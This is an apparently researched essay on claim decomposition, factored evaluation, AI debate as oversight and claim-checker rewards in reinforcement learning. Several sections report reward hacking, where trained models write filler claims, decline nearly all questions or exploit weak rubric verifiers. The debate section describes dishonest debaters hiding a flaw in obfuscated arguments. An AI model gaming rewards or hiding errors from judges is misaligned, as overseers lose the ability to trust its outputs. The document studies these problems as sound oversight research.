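Other papers also find that splitting claims does not reliably help. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that having GPT-4 judge atomic facts instead of whole claims barely changed its accuracy but cost two to four times as much. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the judges it tested did not do best at the level of detail that existing methods produce. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped only when each part came with evidence chosen for that part, and that reusing the evidence for the whole claim could make the results worse.

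The pattern is partly encouraging for factored evaluation, which is designed to help a weak judge evaluate a complex text. But the pieces in these experiments were mostly factual claims. Even for these, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that retrieval and judgment errors remained a limit after it improved the splitting. One recurring error was accepting a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

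### Judging a film review one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested factored evaluation on arguments. In each trial, an expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a tree to support the claim, whether or not it was true, with subclaims below the claim and quotations from the review below the subclaims. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

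Each judge saw one step of the tree without the rest. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a subclaim was given its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and Ought counted the main claim as true only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The judges could not tell true claims from false ones from the claims alone. With the full trees, they accepted 11 claims, and 10 of those were true, a precision of 91%. But they rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, so recall was 42%. Accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false.

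These are best-case results, because Ought chose the settings for combining judgments after seeing the data. The table shows how much the settings matter. A percentile of 1 means the most sceptical judge largely decides whether a step passes, and a percentile of 50 uses the median judge.

| Percentile of judgments | Probability needed to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
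| 1 | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50 | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the rule for combining their judgments strongly affected the result. This happened in trees that averaged only about four steps.

The judges accepted some false claims because they didn't notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and welcomed the film's spread. But the reviewer was pleased that the film's artistic view of history had spread. The second expert could answer only with quotations, so couldn't point out that the conclusion didn't follow from the subclaims.

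Of the nine false claims that passed in Ought's detailed analysis, eight involved missing evidence that the judges overlooked, and eight involved steps that were too complex. Dividing the argument had not made those steps easy, partly because the judges still had to decide whether the subclaims, even if true, were enough to support the claim above them.

Splitting also removed context. One claim described the activists in a film as high-school students, and quotations calling them "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. The review as a whole made clear that they were adults, but the evidence was scattered through it. In other cases, a true claim failed because two paragraphs together conveyed an opinion that no short quotation expressed.

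The experiment shows that judges who see only one step can sometimes identify a bad argument. It gives less information about hard inferences, because Ought's employees wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees.

### Subquestions written by an AI model

Recchia and colleagues tested whether AI-written subquestions help people check an AI model's answers. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knew that the model was usually but not always right, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

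A randomly chosen half also received six subquestions from GPT-4. For a sentence about crying at a funeral, two were about the exact meanings of the Lojban words "klaku" and "krixa". Both can be looked up in a dictionary, so they are good leaf questions for a search. Participants could ignore any subquestions that didn't seem useful.

| How people reached their answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, subquestions and online research | 73% |
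| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| Online research without AI help | 73% |
| Accepting every answer from GPT-4 | 75% |

The subquestions did not improve accuracy. In the first wave of the experiment, people who received them got 72% correct, compared with 74% for people who did not. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned a bonus for correct answers and could stop researching once they felt finished.

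The group without AI help had only ten people, so its average is uncertain. But two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. Online research could therefore settle many more of the questions than most participants managed to.

Poor subquestions may be part of the reason. Experts reviewed the 72 subquestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly and judged 28 (39%) likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. Every question had at least one useful subquestion, but participants lacked the expert knowledge that made it easy to recognise. GPT-4's priority ratings were only moderately helpful, as experts considered about half of its high-priority subquestions useful.

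Doing research made participants more confident even in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted GPT-4's final answer more whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. If so, their mistake was in how they combined the evidence. For example, an argument about a contract can state the law correctly but misapply it at the end, and finding the correct rule online would then make the wrong conclusion more convincing.

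The experiment mainly tested whether an AI model could find useful subquestions and whether people could use them. It was not a full test of factored evaluation, because each participant saw the whole question and GPT-4's answer before starting, rather than only one part.

Recchia and colleagues also built an automated version around SAFE. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question, then wrote subquestions relevant to the choice and a one-sentence answer to each. It filtered out statements that a Google search could not verify, and SAFE checked the remaining answers. Finally, Claude chose an answer based on the original question, the subquestions and SAFE's analysis.

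This did no better than asking a model directly, plausibly because a search can confirm what a legal rule is without showing whether it applies to the events in the question. Claude still had to make that judgment at the end. The models are old, and a newer one would probably write better subquestions, but it would also do better when asked directly.

Recchia and colleagues got a similar result from fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two best researchers had searched, hoping it would learn to investigate the same way. It produced new research records in the same style, but using them to choose answers was no better than asking the model directly.

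### The case for supervising each step

Ought also had a broader reason to divide up reasoning. Developers often train an AI system by rewarding good results, which gives them little control over how the system reaches those results. In its 2018 account of Factored Cognition, Ought proposed supervising the reasoning as well, so that a bad result could occur only if people had approved every step leading to it. Ought acknowledged that this guarantees nothing, but considered it a better starting point.

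Supervising the reasoning is especially attractive when nobody can check the result in time. For example, nobody can yet score a forecast of how a policy will affect rents in 2040, but a judge can assess whether the data are right, whether the comparison is fair and whether there is good reason to expect the trend to continue.

In a 2022 piece he called a rant, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to the proposal, comparing it to a giant bureaucracy. He argued that large organisations already divide problems among people who each see a small part, and that they often handle hard problems badly. In his view, much of the difficulty lies in finding a good way to divide a problem, which usually requires understanding it first.

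Ought had recognised a version of this difficulty. A person who sees only one problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, for 15 minutes, lacks the concepts that someone working through the book would have spent weeks acquiring. Ought suggested that the tree could include questions about method, such as "What approach should we take to this problem?", which could have their own subquestions. This may help, but people still have to recognise a good approach.

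Wentworth's objection is weaker against factored evaluation than against dividing up the original work. The expert or AI system that proposes an answer can also propose the tree of reasons for it, as in Ought's film experiment, so the judges only need to assess the steps. But the expert or system being judged then chooses which steps the judges see, and may choose them to hide a mistake.

### Mistakes that nobody can locate

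Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after testing debate as a way to oversee AI. In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers, and a judge decides between them after looking at part of the argument. Their experiments used people as both debaters and judges. On physics questions, a debater defending a wrong answer could build a long argument that was certainly flawed somewhere, but whose flaw the opponent couldn't find. They called these obfuscated arguments.

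They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but there is no known practical way to find its factors with ordinary computers. In a slightly simplified version of their example, a dishonest debater claims that it is prime and gives two reasons, where X is some large number:

- It has no prime factor below X.
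- It has no prime factor between X and its square root.

If both statements were true, the number would be prime. Exactly one is false, because the smaller of the two prime factors is either below X or above it. An honest opponent knows this but can't tell which statement to attack. Anyone who could always tell could find the factor in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a debate, since an honest debater could explain why testing whether a number is prime is easier than factoring it. They were more concerned about ordinary arguments, where no such difference is apparent. An honest argument can also be long and complicated, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it has a mistake somewhere, so the judge sees much the same exchange whichever debater is honest.

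Spot checks are unlikely to settle whether an argument is sound if a single false step can make its conclusion wrong. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks five steps at random has only a 5% chance of finding it. If the conclusion would be wrong only when at least 20 steps were false, the same check would find a false step in at least 68% of the cases where the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument if they can check all of it, or if it would fail only when it had many separate flaws.

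The problem also affects factored evaluation without a debate. A tree may contain subquestions that look reasonable but that nobody involved can answer correctly. Each answer would then seem plausible by itself, even though at least one was wrong.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a reply called prover-estimator debate. According to a summary from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, they wanted to stop a dishonest debater from using little computing power to create a problem that the honest debater would need far more to solve. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each. The prover must then choose an estimate to challenge and argue that it is too high or too low.

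In the RSA-2048 example, an estimator that doesn't know where the factor lies could give each statement a probability of 50%. To win, the prover would need to show that one of these estimates is wrong in a particular direction, which requires knowing which half of the range contains the factor. A dishonest prover doesn't know this either, so hiding the mistake no longer helps it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this kind of debate without much more computing power than its opponent, but only under certain conditions. The main one is that a correct answer must have a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make little difference to the probability of the conclusion. A chain of 20 steps that must all hold is unstable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 95% lowers that of the conclusion to 36%.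 The judge must also be able to decide the simplest subclaims correctly.

The result is a theorem about AI systems that play the game well, not an experiment. It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. Causal claims backed by several independent kinds of evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, seem more likely to have them than claims that rest on long chains of reasoning. Knowledge from experience may be a poor fit, because a forecaster with a good sense of which trends will last may be unable to explain it step by step.

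### From one level to many

A claim checker's tree has only one level, so its failure on an inference claim doesn't show that a deeper tree would fail too. The checker could divide "the subsidy lowered rents" into further questions:

- How much did rents change in cities with and without the subsidy?
- Did rents in the two groups move together in earlier years?
- Did the subsidised cities change anything else at the same time?

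A search might answer the first two directly and find useful evidence on the third. DeepFact-Eval, which asks follow-up questions, offers some support for this approach, although it also reads far more text than the one-level checkers.

Breaking a claim down further can't supply missing evidence, such as the direct comparisons needed for the claim about construction scheduling. Someone also has to judge, at every level, whether the answers below support the claim above. As Carroll's Tortoise showed, adding premises doesn't remove that step.

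More levels also mean more judgments that can go wrong. Suppose every question in a tree has three subquestions, and each judgment is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others. A tree with two levels below the root needs 13 judgments, and all of them are correct 51% of the time. With three levels, it needs 40, and all are correct 13% of the time.

Repeating each judgment can help. If three independent judges vote on every step, the majority is right 99.3% of the time, and all 40 steps are right 75% of the time. But judges often make the same mistake. In Ought's film experiment, so many judges missed the gap in the argument about China that the false claim passed. Three copies of one language model would probably share even more of their errors.

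Ought compared trees with one and two levels and found no clear difference, but its judges saw more text in some of the two-level steps, and both kinds of tree were small. A better test would use inference claims with known answers and give every group of judges the same total reading time. One group could judge the whole argument, another a one-level list and a third a deeper tree. Half the trees should be arguments for false claims, as about half of Ought's were, and the people who write them should have a strong incentive to hide the weak step.

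## What happens when claim verdicts are used as training rewards

A claim checker's mistakes matter more when its verdicts help to train a model. Wrongly rejecting a sound conclusion lowers one score in an evaluation, but in training it makes the model less likely to write such conclusions.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. The training algorithm makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over thousands of questions. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, and researchers call it reward hacking when that makes the answers worse.

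### A reward for support and a reward for avoiding contradiction

VeriScore takes about two minutes to check an answer, which is too slow for this kind of training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran its steps in parallel and reduced this to less than five seconds. Their reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$R = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J$$

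S is again the number of supported claims, and T is the number of all claims. J is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the model before this training, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, with λ and μ weighting the last two.

The reward includes the relevance term because of an early failure. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model generated a statement that he was an immigration attorney and a disclaimer that it had few details about him, followed by many correct facts about immigration law.

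For their main model, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1, which removes the separate reward for detail. The 1 in the denominator of the first term still slightly favours longer answers. An answer with one correctly supported claim gets 0.50 from this term, and an answer with ten gets 0.91.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with passages from web pages, and the reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. A separate penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. When this penalty was too weak, the trained model got its rewards by writing short, uninformative answers.

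### How each reward treats an inference

Suppose an answer contains ten lookup claims that the checker supports and two correct inferences that it marks unsupported because no page states them. The table compares the first term of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward, which I call the support reward, with the binary reward. I calculated these figures from the formulas, not from experiments.

| Answer | Support reward | Binary reward |
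|---|---|---|
| Ten supported lookup claims | 10/11 = 0.91 | 1 |
| The same, plus two correct inferences | 10/13 = 0.77 | 1 |
| The same ten, plus two wrong inferences that nothing contradicts | 10/13 = 0.77 | 1 |
| The same ten, plus one claim that a page contradicts | 10/12 = 0.83 | 0 |
| The same ten, plus ten true but irrelevant claims | 20/21 = 0.95 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 |

Under the support reward, deleting the two correct inferences raises the score by 0.14. The relevance term adds at most 0.1, too little to offset this. Even if the judge preferred only the version with the inferences, that version would score 0.87 and the shorter one 0.91. The detail term is the same for both versions, since each has ten supported claims. Together, the two correct inferences also lower the score more than one claim that a page contradicts.

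More generally, suppose the checker would support one further claim with probability p. Ignoring the other terms, adding that claim raises the expected reward only if

$$\frac{S+p}{T+2} > \frac{S}{T+1}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad p > \frac{S}{T+1}$$

The right-hand side is the answer's current score, so the threshold for an inference rises as the rest of the answer improves. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment, the average answer had 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims before training, and 29.0 supported and 10.8 unsupported claims afterwards. With these averages, the threshold rises from about 0.50 to 0.71.

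The effect also depends on which claims the checker extracts. VeriScore's prompt leaves out hypotheticals, so "the subsidy might lower rents" may go unpenalized even when "the subsidy will lower rents" counts as unsupported. Training could therefore teach a model to hedge its inferences, which is an improvement only where the evidence is uncertain.

As long as nothing contradicts the two inferences, the binary reward is the same whether they are right, wrong, or left out. It therefore doesn't train the model to favor sound inferences, but it does slightly discourage any claim that might be contradicted. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being contradicted, an answer with twelve claims would earn the reward 54% of the time and one with ten would earn it 60% of the time.

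Nobody seems to have published a count of inference claims before and after training with either reward, so we don't know whether these claims become rarer or more common. The available counts are only suggestive. Chen, Asai and colleagues' binary reward reduced the average number of claims in biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Most of the lost claims were probably invented details, as one would expect in biographies. The researchers also noticed that a model trained with VeriScore verdicts tended to write general, trivially true statements.

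People could test this directly by sorting the claims in answers from before and after training into lookup claims and inferences, then judging which inferences were sound. Analytical questions would be more informative than requests for biographies because their answers contain more inferences.

### Reported gains and an attempt to reproduce them

Both teams reported large improvements. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and tested it on six sets of questions. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose by 23%. GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers above the original's 54.4% of the time. The team did not have people check the results.

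Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, another open model. The share of incorrect claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the binary reward and to 40.6% with a VeriScore reward. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a language model picks its answers as better, barely changed with the binary reward (54.7 to 53.9) but fell to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward.

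Amatya, Setty and colleagues (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' but not the binary reward. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method and compared the resulting models on two sets of short questions and two sets that call for long answers. No method significantly beat the original model overall.

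Two methods made significant gains on long answers. FAITH's biographies shrank to about three words, so its high precision means little. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method raised F1@K on biographies by 0.017 when irrelevant claims were not counted. The table compares that method's published results with the reproduction. Alpaca-Fact is a set of factual questions and instructions.

| Measure | Published, before and after | Reproduced, before and after |
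|---|---|---|
| Precision, biographies | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| Precision, Alpaca-Fact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 64.7 |
| Supported claims, biographies | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Supported claims, Alpaca-Fact | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

The reproduction doesn't show that the original result was wrong. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about 11% as many as the original, and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The reward hardly rose during training, so the model may not have had time to learn the rewarded behavior. The comparison also covers only one 8-billion-parameter model, four English datasets and one training run per method.

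A separate comparison in *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. The paper trained several models with both rewards while testing a rival method. The table shows average scores across five question sets, using a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
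| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B improved by more than six points with either reward, although the researchers had an interest in their own method doing better. That improvement makes short training a more plausible explanation for the null result on the same model. But the two smaller Qwen models barely changed, so the original gains may not carry over to other models and measures.

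Another of the five methods, KnowRL, shows how a reward can make a model stop answering. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an incorrect answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. In several of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up declining almost every question, though this did not happen in a run with the published settings and an initial round of supervised training.

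The published KnowRL model had a similar problem. It declined 93% of 500 factual questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure excluded the questions it declined.

### True claims that don't answer the question

Amatya and colleagues call supported but irrelevant claims "filler claims". In one case, the model said it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer received a support reward of 0.93. The run did not include the relevance term, but that term could have lowered the answer's reward by at most 0.1.

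After training with the full reward, 36% of the model's biographies contained filler claims. The reward may not have caused them, because every method that produced long answers had filler in 36% to 46% of its biographies. The published averages imply that filler claims fell from about 1.4 to about 1.1 per biography after training, but rose from 4.0 to 4.4 on Alpaca-Fact.

The original experiment gives better evidence that this kind of reward encourages filler, because it trained the model for longer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues varied the terms in their reward and measured how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the answers it gave before training.

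| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term to precision improved both factual measures but made the answers less helpful. The model had added general, correct statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance term largely prevented this, unless the weight on detail was high.

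Filler also inflates evaluation scores. When Amatya and colleagues stopped counting irrelevant claims as supported, precision for the methods that produced long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. These drops are upper estimates because many of the claims labeled irrelevant may have been relevant. Two of the researchers audited 300 claims and, among those on which they agreed, confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels.

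The same audit found that VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. So even without the added difficulty of inference, a reward based on these verdicts would often penalise claims that the search results support.

### What a stronger verifier changes

Some developers use a rubric instead of a claim checker. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a particular question, such as whether it names a drug's main side effect. A language model, the verifier, judges each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. Like a claim score, this reward combines many small verdicts into one number.

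In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong verifier. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in both fields.

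The three panel members unanimously rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak verifier newly counted as met during training, from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, this share stayed between 15% and 28%. The panel's scores for the models trained with the weak verifier soon levelled off, while the weak verifier's scores kept rising.

In about 18% of the wrongly credited cases, the verifier had inferred a required claim that the answer never stated. A claim checker that rejects a sound inference makes the opposite mistake. Making a checker more willing to infer could therefore replace wrong rejections with wrong credit, which a model can learn to exploit during training.

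Even with the strong verifier, better rubric scores didn't mean better answers. When the panel judged medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. They did not test this explanation by changing the weights, but it is a reason to doubt that a more accurate claim checker would fix the support reward. If no evidence settles an inference, "unsupported" is the correct verdict, and the formula still penalises the model for writing the inference.

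### Evaluation and training at AI companies

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes a grader with web access that looks for factual errors in the model's answers. People who assessed the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI presented the grader as a way to evaluate the model, not as a source of training rewards.

Company researchers have published experiments that use claim verdicts to train small open models. Chen, Kulikov and most of their colleagues work at Meta. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Baidu trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. These experiments don't show whether the companies use the method for their leading products.

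### Rewards that leave room for inference

A checker could abstain on inference claims and leave them out of both S and T. The example answer would then score 0.91 with or without its two inferences. But a wrong inference would not lower the score, and a model could learn to phrase doubtful facts as conclusions. The checker would also have to recognise inferences reliably, but Han and colleagues' program often sorted claims wrongly.

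Li and colleagues leave out undecided claims earlier, before the main training. They check claims from the original model's answers against Wikipedia and label each one supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The supported claims become a checklist of facts that a good answer should include. The supported and refuted claims also train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true, so the main training needs no searches.

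Claims without enough information don't enter either set, so the small model isn't trained to treat them as false. But it still scores every claim in a new answer, and it may give an inference a low score simply because the inference is unlike anything in its training data.

Another option is to penalise only contradictions but still score claims separately. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried this by rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict. The trained model made correct but less relevant statements, and its answers became less helpful. Under this reward, adding uncontradicted claims raises the score of an answer even if its error remains. An answer with one contradicted claim in ten scores 0.90, and adding ten uncontradicted claims raises that to 0.95.

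Luo and colleagues use verdicts to write better training examples rather than as a direct reward. They label each step of a model's reasoning reliable or unreliable, based on the share of its claims that VeriScore marks as supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever depends on unreliable steps, and they train the model on the result. Softening could keep an inference as a possibility, which is often the right way to state it. But a step that makes a sound inference no page supports would still tend to be labeled unreliable.

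A reward could also score inferences separately. Suppose a second judge rates each inference from −1 for clearly unsound to 1 for clearly sound, and the reward adds a tenth of the average rating to the score for lookup claims. The example answer would get 1.01 with two clearly sound inferences, 0.91 with no inferences and 0.81 with two clearly unsound ones. Unlike the other rewards, this one would encourage sound inferences and discourage unsound ones, if the judge could tell them apart.

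*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More (2025)* describes a limited version of such a judge. A language model checks whether the given evidence entails each sentence of the reasoning, and the reward combines these verdicts with whether the final answer is correct. The judge could accept a conclusion that follows from several passages together. It would still reject conclusions that the evidence makes likely but does not entail, and the reward requires questions with known answers.

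A judge that checks harder inferences would have to read more widely. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per sentence, so using it to check two inferences in each of 16,000 answers, roughly the number in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' training run, would cost about $37,000. A large company could afford that, though the checks would probably slow training considerably.

Accuracy is a greater obstacle than cost. Wu and colleagues' program often misjudged changes to the reasoning in research reports. Training would also push the model towards inferences that the judge wrongly accepts, as it did with the weak rubric verifier. The judge could become less accurate as the model's answers changed, so a developer would have to keep testing it on new answers throughout training.
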